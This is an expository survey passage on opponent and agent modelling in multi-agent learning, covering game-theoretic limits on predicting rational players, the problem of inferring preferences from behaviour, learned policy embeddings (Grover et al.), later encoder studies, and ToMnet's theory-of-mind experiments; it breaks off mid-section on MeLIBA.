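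The difficulty is the same as with a combination lock, where each wrong guess rules out only one combination. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that a learner trying to identify a single string of $n$ binary digits may need $2^n - 1$ queries, even if it can also propose answers and have a teacher check them.

An opponent can build a combination lock into its strategy. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes an automaton for the prisoner's dilemma that uses half its states for a cycle of agreed moves and the other half for a punishment chain. Any departure from the cycle leads to the chain, and the only way out is to play a secret, randomly chosen sequence of moves. If the automaton has 20 states, a newcomer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing its way round the cycle at the first attempt. If it fails, it must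 find the ten-move sequence that leads out of the chain. The expected time to learn such automata grows exponentially with their size.

Mor and colleagues made learning feasible again by assuming that the opponent uses the simplest automaton that can enforce a given pair of average payoffs. For 20 states, this assumption reduces the roughly $10^{58}$ ways to wire up an automaton to fewer than 192,000 candidates, which a program can check one by one. The reduction does not apply to the lock-building opponent, which violates the assumption.

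### When both sides learn

A modelled agent may itself be modelling the ego agent. Its behaviour then depends on what it learns about the ego agent, and the ego agent's prior has to allow for this.

The best-known positive result is in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). In an infinitely repeated game, each of two players knows its own payoffs, discounts later ones and plays a best response to its beliefs about the other's strategy. The crucial condition is that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player has actually chosen. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under these conditions both players eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

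Predicting another agent's future play means predicting only the moves that will actually happen. Two players who always cooperate can predict each other perfectly without either learning whether the other would have forgiven a defection.

The condition is also more demanding than it sounds. Sandroni and Werlang (1995) point out in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that a requirement of this type is weak in a game with a fixed number of rounds. It is stronger in an infinite game, because it also applies to events that nobody can observe in finite time, such as a partner cooperating forever.

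For some small sets of strategies, each player's beliefs can cover what the other will do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer's paper. Every strategy in the set is a grim trigger with a deadline. It cooperates until some round, then defects for good, and it defects sooner if the other player does. A player that expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, which is another grim trigger with an earlier deadline. The best response is always in the set, so beliefs that cover the set also cover the other player's strategy.

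John Nachbar argued in 1997 that most games offer no plausible set of this kind. His objection applies to matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. After some rounds, the player who wants a match estimates the other's chance of showing heads at 0.48. Tails is now the better choice, so that player shows tails with certainty. The other player reasons in the same way. Each follows a definite rule while believing the other tosses a coin, so neither player's beliefs include the other's real strategy. The two fictitious players at rock-paper-scissors, who repeated the same move in long runs, had this problem too.

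Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a limit on prediction that holds for every prior and every way of learning from observed actions. It applies to two-player games like matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss and in every equilibrium both players randomise over all their actions. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount, and each player learns only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and discount the future. If the shifts are small enough, for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other.

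The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If one player were certain to show heads, a good predictor would know this and respond with certainty too. The first player would foresee that response and switch, so the prediction would be wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs.

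In Foster and Young's example, player B predicts that A will show heads with probability 0.127. Heads and tails would be equally good for B only if B's payoffs balanced exactly at that number, and payoffs drawn from a continuous range do so with probability zero. Only finitely many histories are possible at any point in the match, so B could hold only finitely many predictions, and the probability of a tie is still zero in every round. Extending the proof to patient players takes much more work.

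The theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's result, which assumed a grain of truth, because the players' beliefs in these games almost never contain one. It rules out a modelling method that works for both players at once when both are perfectly rational. It depends on exact maximisation, so it does not cover players who make occasional mistakes or randomise when two actions are nearly equally good. It also places no limit on modelling an opponent whose rule is fixed.

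### An oracle for players who model each other

If each player tries to predict the other by simulating it, the simulated player must in turn simulate the first, and the calculation never ends. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this endless simulation with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

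Suppose a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle picks one at random with equal odds. The program then produces each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

The set of strategies that a program with access to this oracle can follow includes all ordinary computable strategies. It also includes the best responses to beliefs about the set itself, so players who reason about each other in this way do have a grain of truth.

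Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That paper concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in and who use Thompson sampling, which means they draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true. Their 2025 paper supplies the missing proof that Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate equilibrium.

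Neither paper offers a practical way to predict an opponent. The strategies are only "limit-computable", which means that a program can get ever closer to the right answer, but with no way to determine how close it is. All the players must also share an oracle, which is itself a strong assumption about the other agents.

### From actions to goals

Predicting what an agent will do is a different problem from working out what it wants. Even if the ego agent knows another agent's policy completely, it cannot work out that agent's preferences from the policy alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

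They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which captures what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Behaviour reveals only the result, $\pi = p(R)$, and at least three pairs fit any policy whatsoever:

- a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything
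- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

All three pairs predict the same actions. In the first, the person wants nothing. In the second, everything they do is exactly what they want, and in the third, it is what they want least.

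Some ambiguities about goals disappear if an observer watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. This one need not, because the planner could be irrational in all of them. In terms of probability, the evidence for a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and without a prior $P(p)$ over planners, this has no value.

Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the three odd pairs, whereas a realistic description of a person has to include their biases. Every realistic pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, with the opposite wants and a planner that acts against those wants. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program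 length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest.

If the ego agent only needs to predict actions in a familiar setting, it can use any of these pairs. The differences between them matter when it has to help. In the corridor example, three steps to the left pointed to the kitchen because Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes that people take efficient routes. For a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want, the same steps point to the front door. A robot that can't rule this out can't determine which door to hold open.

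A common solution is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are exponentially more likely to choose better actions. This assumption about the planner is wrong when people repeat the same mistake rather than err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some "normative assumptions" about planners or rewards are unavoidable. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions and that a program could use them too.

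### Taking the prior from other agents

Interpreting an agent's behaviour requires a prior, which can't come from that agent's history alone but can come from the histories of other agents. Learned methods train on records of many agents and use what those agents have in common as the prior, in place of a list written by a designer.

The ego agent in the prisoner's dilemma could use such records to decide whether to risk a defection. Suppose that of 1,000 earlier partners, 300 cooperated unconditionally, 650 played tit-for-tat and 50 played grim trigger. At the payoffs used above, the test defection would gain the agent 9.0 on average. If 50 had cooperated unconditionally and 300 had played grim trigger, the agent would lose 10.0 on average.

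An agent can estimate these proportions from the records only if someone in them defected, because even a thousand matches of unbroken cooperation contain no evidence about forgiveness. The estimates are also reliable only to the extent that new partners resemble earlier ones. An ego agent that relies on the first set of figures will test its partners by defecting, and if most of them are grim triggers, it will destroy the cooperation it already had.

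## Learning a vector that represents a policy

An ego agent can sort its earlier partners into cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim triggers only if someone has already described those strategies. Nobody has such a list for a simulated wrestling robot, whose policy turns 120 measurements into eight joint torques at every step. In 2018 Grover and colleagues proposed that a network should learn for itself how agents differ, using episodes played by many agents. An episode is one complete run of an interaction, such as a single match. The network takes an episode as input and returns an embedding, a vector that represents the agent that played it.

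The method needs each agent's observations and actions, and a record of which episodes came from the same agent. It does not need the agent's program, reward or goals. Grover and colleagues call the method unsupervised because nobody has to label an agent as aggressive or cautious, or say what it was trying to do.

### Imitating an agent in a different episode

Grover and colleagues trained a single network to imitate all the agents, with an extra input that specifies which agent to imitate. This is a compromise between two other designs. A separate network for each agent would have little data to learn from, and none would help with a new agent. A single network without the extra input would have plenty of data but would ignore the differences between agents.

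The encoder $f_\theta$ turns an episode $e$ into a vector $f_\theta(e)$. The decoder $\pi_\phi$ receives this vector together with an observation $o$ and gives a probability for each action $a$. The symbols $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the two networks' weights. With $n$ agents, and $E_i$ for the set of agent $i$'s episodes, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\substack{e_1, e_2 \sim E_i \\ e_1 \neq e_2}}\left[\sum_{(o,a)\in e_1} \log \pi_\phi\big(a \mid o, f_\theta(e_2)\big)\right].$$

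The encoder reads $e_2$, and the decoder has to predict what the same agent did in $e_1$.

The encoder must read a different episode from the one the decoder predicts, because otherwise it could pass on what happened in that episode, including chance outcomes. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal odds, and in one episode of ten moves it goes left eight times. If the decoder has to predict that same episode, a forecast of 80 per cent left has a total logarithmic penalty of 5.0, compared with 6.9 for the correct forecast of 50 per cent, so training would favour the wrong forecast. On a new episode by the same agent, the 80 per cent forecast has an average penalty of 9.2, while the correct one still has 6.9. With separate episodes, the encoder can improve the predictions only by passing on what stays the same from one episode to the next.

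With this objective, the network also learns a prior from the training agents. If half of them cooperated 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent, a perfectly trained network would make the same forecasts as Bayes' rule applied to a handwritten list of those two types.

The training agents can leave out some kinds of behaviour, just as a list of candidate policies can. If a new agent cooperates 60 per cent of the time, which falls between two groups of training agents, Bayes' rule settles on one of the groups. A network may instead make a forecast between the two, but nothing in its training guarantees this. How well the method handles new agents therefore depends on how well the network generalises to behaviour that the training agents didn't show.

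### Telling agents apart

Grover and colleagues added a second objective, agent identification, which rewards the encoder for placing episodes by the same agent close together. It uses three episodes at a time:

- a reference episode by agent $i$, with embedding $r$
- a positive episode, also by agent $i$, with embedding $p$
- a negative episode by some other agent $j$, with embedding $n$

The triplet loss compares two distances:

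$$d = \left(1 + \exp\left(\lVert r - n\rVert - \lVert r - p\rVert\right)\right)^{-2}.$$

If the negative lies at distance 2 from the reference and the positive at distance 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 and the loss is $(1 + 4.48)^{-2}$, or 0.033. Swapping the distances gives $(1 + 0.22)^{-2}$, or 0.668, and equal distances give 0.25. The loss depends only on the difference between the distances, so a negative at 10 and a positive at 8.5 also give 0.033.

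The loss does not reward the encoder for separating two agents with identical policies. For such agents, the positive and the negative are equally likely to be the closer one, so a loss of 0.033 on one triplet comes with a loss of 0.668 on another. The average is 0.35, higher than the 0.25 the encoder gets by keeping all the episodes at equal distances.

But the triplet loss does reward the encoder for picking up anything that reliably gives an agent away, even if it has no bearing on how the agent chooses its actions. Imitation, in turn, gives the encoder no direct reason to separate two agents whose actions are hard to tell apart. Grover and colleagues regard the objectives as complementary and combine them by minimising the imitation penalty plus $\lambda$ times the triplet loss. They chose the weight $\lambda$ from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 by testing each on held-out interactions. Training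 then works as follows:

1. Take an agent and draw two different episodes by it, a positive and a reference.
2. Encode the reference and compute the penalty for predicting the positive episode's actions from it.
3. Draw a negative episode by another agent and compute the triplet loss.
4. Add $\lambda$ times the triplet loss to the imitation penalty, and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the sum.
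5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other agents, then start again from step 1 with the next agent.

With 15 agents, one pass makes 15 × 14 = 210 adjustments.

The encoder uses a small network to turn each observation-action pair into a vector, then averages these vectors to get the episode's embedding. The ego agent encodes an episode that the opponent played earlier and feeds this embedding to its own policy throughout the next match.

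### New pairs and new agents

Researchers usually test a machine learning model on examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data. This can be misleading with interacting agents, because one match often carries information about another. If Alice usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Charlie, a model can infer that Alice would probably beat Charlie. It has no basis for that inference if the training data contain only matches between Alice and Bob and between Charlie and Davis.

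To keep track of this, Grover and colleagues draw an agent-interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and a line joins two agents whose episodes are in the data. They use it to define two tests:

- **Weak generalisation** adds new lines between existing points. Alice and Bob both appear in the training data, but never against each other, and the model has to deal with a match between them.
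- **Strong generalisation** adds new points. Charlie and Davis are absent from training. The model sees a few of their episodes and has to deal with others.

Strong generalisation still requires some data on the newcomer, since the encoder needs at least one episode to read.

The names vary even between papers by the same researchers. In a shorter paper from the same year, *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs*, Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) use "weak" for new episodes between agents who have already met and "intermediate" for the case of Alice and Bob.

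### Wrestling robots

The first test used RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game between two robots with legs, introduced in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017). Grover and colleagues trained 25 agents by reinforcement learning, some against copies of themselves and others in pairs. Every agent then played every other agent ten times, for 3,000 matches in total. To test weak generalisation, they trained the encoder on about 60 per cent of the pairs. To test strong generalisation, they trained it on matches among 15 of the agents, leaving five agents for validation and five for testing.

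The researchers measured how tightly the embeddings cluster by dividing the average distance between embeddings of the same agent by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the embeddings don't distinguish between agents. They also trained a classifier to predict a win, loss or draw from the embeddings of the two opponents.

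| Training objective | Clustering ratio, weak | Clustering ratio, strong | Outcome accuracy, weak | Outcome accuracy, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Combined | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The clustering held up well with new agents. Surprisingly, imitation alone clustered the agents slightly better than the objective designed for it.

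Outcome prediction generalised less well to new agents. Accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.56 for the combined method and from 0.71 to 0.60 for imitation alone. The encoder could still recognise a new agent from one match to the next, but the classifier predicted winners from the embeddings less reliably. It is unclear whether imitation is really better than the combined method here, because the five test agents form only ten pairs and play only 100 matches, so the difference of 0.04 comes to about four matches.

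Grover and colleagues then trained new wrestlers against five of the agents and tested them against five others. Some received an embedding of the opponent as an extra input, and a baseline wrestler of similar size did not. All of them learned to win almost every match against their training opponents. Against the held-out opponents, the wrestlers with embeddings won more often than the baseline, and those with the combined embeddings did best. The wrestlers with embeddings performed worse when given another opponent's embedding or a vector of zeros, so their policies depended on the embedding's contents.

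The new wrestlers also fought each other, which tested the encoder on agents that did not exist when it was trained. The wrestler with combined embeddings won 67 per cent of its matches against the baseline and lost about 32 per cent. It won 61 per cent against the wrestler with imitation embeddings and 57 per cent against the one with identification embeddings. Grover and colleagues describe the overall margin as "not very large".

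The baseline had no information about the opponent's earlier matches, so the experiment shows that a summary of past behaviour helps. It can't show whether this encoder summarises that behaviour better than an alternative would, such as a policy with its own memory.

### Speakers and listeners

The second test was cooperative. In ParticleWorld, a speaker sees the colour of a target landmark and sends a message of binary digits to a listener, which has to move to that landmark. Both receive a lower reward the farther the listener ends up from the target. Grover and colleagues made the speakers differ by blocking one or two of the seven digits. There are 7 ways to block one digit and 21 ways to block two, which gives 28 speakers. Each of the 28 listeners learned with only two of these speakers.

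Here the encoder had to represent listeners so that a new speaker could adapt its messages to each one. The speaker trained with six listeners, and the researchers tested it on four others.

| Speaker's extra input | Clustering ratio, weak | Clustering ratio, strong | Reward with training listeners | Reward with test listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −11.66 | −18.99 |
| Imitation embedding | 0.58 | 0.86 | −11.68 | −17.75 |
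| Identification embedding | 0.50 | 0.82 | −11.68 | −17.68 |
| Combined embedding | 0.54 | 0.85 | −11.77 | −17.20 |

The combined embedding improved the test reward from −18.99 to −17.20, closing about a quarter of the gap to the ordinary speaker's reward with its training listeners. The improvement may have been limited because the embedding placed two episodes by the same new listener almost as far apart as episodes by different ones (the clustering ratios were above 0.8).

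Even this result required an easier version of the task. When Grover and colleagues tried to train one speaker with all 28 listeners at once, no method learned a useful policy, with or without embeddings. So they used only the 14 listeners that had earned the highest rewards in their original training.

### How general the method is

Grover and colleagues present their method as suitable for "any multiagent system", which is right in one sense. The same two objectives worked when the agents' actions were torques and when they were messages, and nobody had to write types, plans or features for either game. To use the method on a new game, a person needs only to record what each agent observed and did.

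But the experiments tested a much narrower claim, because the held-out agents came from the same population as the training agents. In RoboSumo, the same training process produced both groups, and every agent was a four-legged robot, although the game offers three different bodies (Ant, Bug and Spider). In ParticleWorld, the held-out listeners came from the same collection as the training ones. The results don't show what would happen with a six-legged robot, a handwritten program or a person.

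The claim that a handful of interactions is enough also applies only to representing a new agent after the encoder has been trained. The encoder learned from 140 matches per agent in the strong test of RoboSumo, and from 1,000 episodes per pair of agents in ParticleWorld. It also needed the modelled agent's own observations, which an opponent rarely shares. Later methods have tried to remove this requirement with encoders that read only the ego agent's data.

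Averaging also limits the encoder, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its parts. If the observations contain nothing about earlier rounds, the encoder can't tell a player who shows rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors from one who plays rock, paper, scissors twice. If each observation includes the player's previous move, the pairs of observation and action differ, and so can the averages. The order hardly matters for an agent that reacts only to its current observation, as all the agents in the 2018 experiments did. Losing the order is a serious problem for an agent that remembers earlier events or learns during an episode. Grover and colleagues left such agents to future work.

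Two later studies measured the effect of averaging. *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a Transformer, a network that relates every step of a sequence to the others. When the network's outputs were averaged over the episode instead of taking the latest one, the accuracy of its action predictions in a navigation task fell from 85.7 to 61.7 per cent, although the ego agent's return hardly changed. *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reused the clustering ratio from 2018. The ratio was 0.74 when the network learned how much weight to give each step, and worsened to 0.82 when all steps counted equally. Both networks had already taken the order of events into account before any averaging, so these figures show the effect of giving every step the same weight, and ignoring order altogether could do more harm.

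Ma and colleagues also tried the 2018 method as a baseline and found it only slightly better than having no agent model. They attribute this to its step-by-step encoding and its averaging, but they did not test that explanation by changing these parts of the baseline.

### Recognising an agent and knowing how to play it

Researchers have built on the 2018 paper by keeping the idea of a learned embedding while changing the encoder, the data and the objectives. Their experiments also make it possible to study what such an embedding contains.

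In *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020) compared the 2018 method with two of their own in four small games, each with five training opponents and five new ones. They estimated how much information each embedding contained about which of the five training opponents was playing, where the maximum is 1.61 nats. In a game where two agents exchange messages, the 2018 method reached 1.20 nats by the end of an episode, compared with 0.86 and 0.70 for their own methods. But more information about identity did not reliably bring a higher return. In this game and a simpler one with a single speaker, the 2018 method did poorly with new opponents.

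The opponents in those two games used different messages for the same colours. An encoder that learns to recognise five such codes has learned little about a sixth, which may explain the poor results. But when Papoudakis and Albrecht added the triplet loss to one of their own methods, the method's returns rose in both games, with familiar and new opponents. The loss made no clear difference in the other two games. It seems to help most when the right action depends heavily on which opponent is present.

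Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, rebuilt the 2018 encoder for two simplified forms of poker, a dice game and a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. They compared it with a Transformer trained only to recognise which episodes came from the same policy. In Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, a classifier choosing among 500 players identified the right one 38.9 per cent of the time with the 2018 embeddings and 57.8 per cent with the Transformer's. The 2018 embeddings were better for predicting how much one player would win from another. They reduced the error by 18.7 per cent compared with always guessing the average, while the Transformer's reduced it by 8.6 per cent.

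Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation explains the difference, because payoffs depend on what players do. The two encoders also have different architectures, so the comparison can't confirm this. The 500 players were networks with random weights, which had never learned to play well.

In Wang and colleagues' most practical test, the ego agent chose from a library of 450 ready-made strategies. For each new opponent, it estimated each strategy's score from that strategy's results against opponents with similar embeddings. With the 2018 embeddings, this did no better than always using the strategy with the best average score. In the dice game, that strategy earned 0.343 per game, and the Transformer's embeddings raised this only to 0.351. Choosing the best strategy for each opponent would have earned 0.538. The method compared embeddings by the angle between them, whereas the 2018 triplet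 loss uses distances, which may have put the older encoder at a disadvantage. But replacing the angle with a learned measure of similarity did not help either encoder. Wang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings contain enough information to recognise an opponent but not enough to exploit it.

A possible cause is that an encoder can recognise an agent without learning its policy, meaning how the agent's actions depend on its situation. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, point out that agents often differ in the situations they end up in or in how often they take each action, and that an encoder can use either difference as a shortcut. In RoboSumo, for example, one wrestler might spend most of its time near the edge of the ring. An encoder could identify it from its position alone, and the decoder could then reproduce the behaviour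 it had memorised for that wrestler. This would satisfy both training objectives, but the decoder would mispredict a new agent that also stays near the edge but fights differently.

Kang and Narasimhan's alternative has no encoder. To model an agent, it freezes the decoder and adjusts the embedding until the decoder best reproduces the agent's actions in the situations the agent faced. They tested it on situations or actions unlike those in the training episodes, to make the shortcuts less useful. In the largest test with a simulated hopping robot, the fitted embeddings identified the policy every time, compared with 76 per cent for the best encoder in the comparison. On Formula One data, they identified the driver 19 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the best encoder. In chess they did worse, at 50 per cent against 70. Kang and Narasimhan did not run the 2018 method itself, so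 how far that method relies on such shortcuts is unknown.

Learned embeddings are nonetheless useful in teamwork. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and decoder to predict players' next actions in a cooking game, with no identification term. They then grouped the embeddings into clusters, each representing a style of play, and trained an agent to work with partners generated from each cluster. During a game, the agent tracks which cluster best predicts its partner's actions and adapts to that style. In a study with 119 human partners, it scored significantly higher than two rival agents.

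## Knowledge about agents in general and about one agent

A network with an encoder stores knowledge about agents in its weights and in an embedding. The weights, which stay fixed after training, hold what the training agents have in common, such as the fact that cooks in a game carry onions to a pot. The embedding holds what sets one agent apart, such as a cook's habit of leaving the dishes to others. The network computes the embedding for a new agent at test time from that agent's behaviour.

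In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) call knowledge about agents in general a general theory of mind, and knowledge about one agent an agent-specific theory of mind. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. The general theory corresponds to a prior, and the agent-specific theory to the posterior obtained by updating that prior with Bayes' rule after some observations of the agent.

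Meta-learning, or learning to learn, can produce both general knowledge about agents and knowledge about one agent. Each training example is a small learning problem, in which the network is given a few episodes of one agent's behaviour and has to predict what that agent does next. Over thousands of these problems with different agents, the network's weights come to encode a procedure for learning about an agent quickly.

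### Why a population becomes a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this procedure approximates Bayes' rule. Suppose training picks agent $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ and records a trajectory $\tau$, which the network gives probability $\pi(\tau)$. The average logarithmic penalty is

$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\log \pi(\tau) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

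The penalty is lowest when $\pi(\tau) = P(\tau)$. If trajectories are simply sequences of actions, the network's forecast for the next one is then

$$\pi(a^t \mid h^t) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h^t)\,P(a^t \mid \theta, h^t),$$

which is the forecast that Bayes' rule gives for a complete list of the training agents, with each agent's prior probability set by how often it turns up in training.

Exact Bayesian calculation is often impractical for a large population. A trained network avoids it by doing most of the computation during training, an approach called amortised inference. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on prediction and simple gambling tasks. Their trained networks behaved much like the ideal Bayesian solutions, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal workings.

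The argument assumes that the new agent comes from the training population and that training finds the minimum, but neither is guaranteed. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes an earlier image-classification experiment with up to $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) tasks, in which a general learning procedure emerged only when the network was large enough and the tasks were varied enough.

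### The three networks of ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet, an observer that watches agents move around small mazes. It has three parts, which they trained together:

| Network | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Past episodes by the agent | A character embedding, the sum of one vector per episode |
| Mental state | The current episode so far, and the character embedding | A mental-state embedding |
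| Prediction | Both embeddings and the current state of the maze | Predictions about the rest of the episode |

In most of the experiments, ToMnet predicted the agent's next action, which objects it would pick up, and which squares it would occupy, with more weight on the near future. Each prediction had a logarithmic loss, and the three losses had equal weight.

ToMnet's character network does much the same job as the encoder of Grover and colleagues. The mental-state network adds a second summary that can change during an episode. ToMnet has no separate objective for telling agents apart.

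Each agent was alone in its maze, and ToMnet only observed. ToMnet's input included the whole maze, even parts hidden from the agent, but not the agent's rewards, program or identity.

### From random walkers to trained agents

The first agents paid no attention to their surroundings. Each had fixed probabilities for five actions (the four directions and staying put), drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ defines what Rabinowitz and colleagues call a species. At $\alpha = 0.01$ nearly every agent has one action that it almost always takes, while at $\alpha = 3$ most agents mix all five. If an agent has taken action $a$ in $n_a$ of $n$ observations, Bayes' rule gives

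$$P(a) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{n + 5\alpha}.$$

After a single step to the left, the probability that the next step is also to the left is 96 per cent for the first species and 25 per cent for the second. ToMnet's predictions were close to those of the formula for whichever species it had trained on, although nobody had given it the formula or the value of $\alpha$.

It also learned to handle a mixture of the two species. If they are equally common, one step to the left does not indicate the species. By Bayes' rule, a second step to the left raises the probability of the more predictable species to 79 per cent, and any other second action lowers it to 5 per cent.

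The next agents moved through mazes that each held four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object and planned the best route to it. Given one past episode of an agent, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that broadly matched what the agent did. Even with no past episodes, it did better than chance, because all agents of this kind share some behaviour, such as moving out of a corner.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then penalised walking so heavily for 20 per cent of the agents that these generally took the nearest object. After observing an agent walk a long way to an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek out the same object again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction favoured a nearby object the next time too. A rough calculation shows why this is sensible. An ordinary agent's preferred object is the nearest about a quarter of the time, so ordinary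 agents taking the nearest object make up 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 of all cases, and reluctant walkers make up another 0.2. After one such episode, the agent is therefore about equally likely to be either kind.

The hardest population consisted of neural networks that had learned by reinforcement. They had to reach a subgoal and then their preferred object. One species was blind, a second saw the surrounding 5 × 5 squares but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and then faced 120 new ones. These were its average penalties on the new agents, where lower is better:

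| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Objects picked up | Squares occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

When the full system received another agent's character embedding, its penalty for predicting the next action rose to 1.69, above the 1.61 it would get by guessing evenly among the five actions. Its predictions therefore depended on which agent the embedding described.

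The full system's penalty was 0.72 on the training agents, almost the same as on the new ones. The system generalised well, but the test was modest because the new agents belonged to the same three species as the training agents and differed in the random starting point of their training. Also, only 30 of the 120 networks were trained separately, because the researchers made four versions of each by swapping the objects' labels.

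A variant of ToMnet with a limit on how much information its embeddings could carry sorted the agents with sight but no memory into two groups its designers hadn't known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

### The false-belief test

In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches a doll called Sally hide a marble and leave the room. Another doll, Anne, then moves the marble. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look where she left it.

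Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze in which an agent with a 5 × 5 view passes its preferred object on the way to a subgoal. When the agent reaches the subgoal, the objects sometimes swap places. If it can see the swap, it becomes much less likely to turn back towards the object's old location, but a swap out of view doesn't change its next move.

ToMnet predicted this pattern even though it observed every swap. In a larger set of randomly generated mazes, it correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect agents less, though its predictions had a less sharp cutoff than the agents' actual field of view. When agents had different fields of view, it inferred from past episodes how far each could see. The results were similar even when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps.

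This shows that ToMnet can predict the behaviour of an agent with outdated information, even when its own information is up to date. It doesn't show that ToMnet represents what the agent believes. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a network could make these predictions using a shortcut based on positions and distances. It might learn that objects more than two squares away rarely affect an agent's next move, and that agents tend to go back to where their preferred object was earlier in the episode. For agents with other fields of view, it would only need to learn a different distance.

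Aru and colleagues say that ToMnet's test score can't rule out such a shortcut, though they don't claim that the network uses one. They recommend checking whether a simple classifier can read the agent's belief from the network's internal activity, then removing the part that seems to encode that belief. If the predictions remain just as good, the network was not relying on that part.

In a further experiment, ToMnet predicted beliefs explicitly. The researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view are more likely to report false beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues say the method probably won't scale in this form, because real agents seldom provide the reports it needs as training labels, and they have beliefs about too many things to predict them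 all.

### Acting under uncertainty about the other agent

An ego agent must act as well as observe, and it may have to act before it knows much about the other agent. A single embedding gives the ego agent's policy no measure of how reliable that embedding is. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with MeLIBA.

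MeLIBA's encoder is part of a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder pair in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single one. The embedding has a lasting part $m$, for the other agent's character, and a changing part $m_t$, for its current state of mind. The model is hierarchical, with $m$ coming from earlier layers of the encoder and $m_t$ from deeper ones. If $q_t$ is the distribution after step $t$, training maximises

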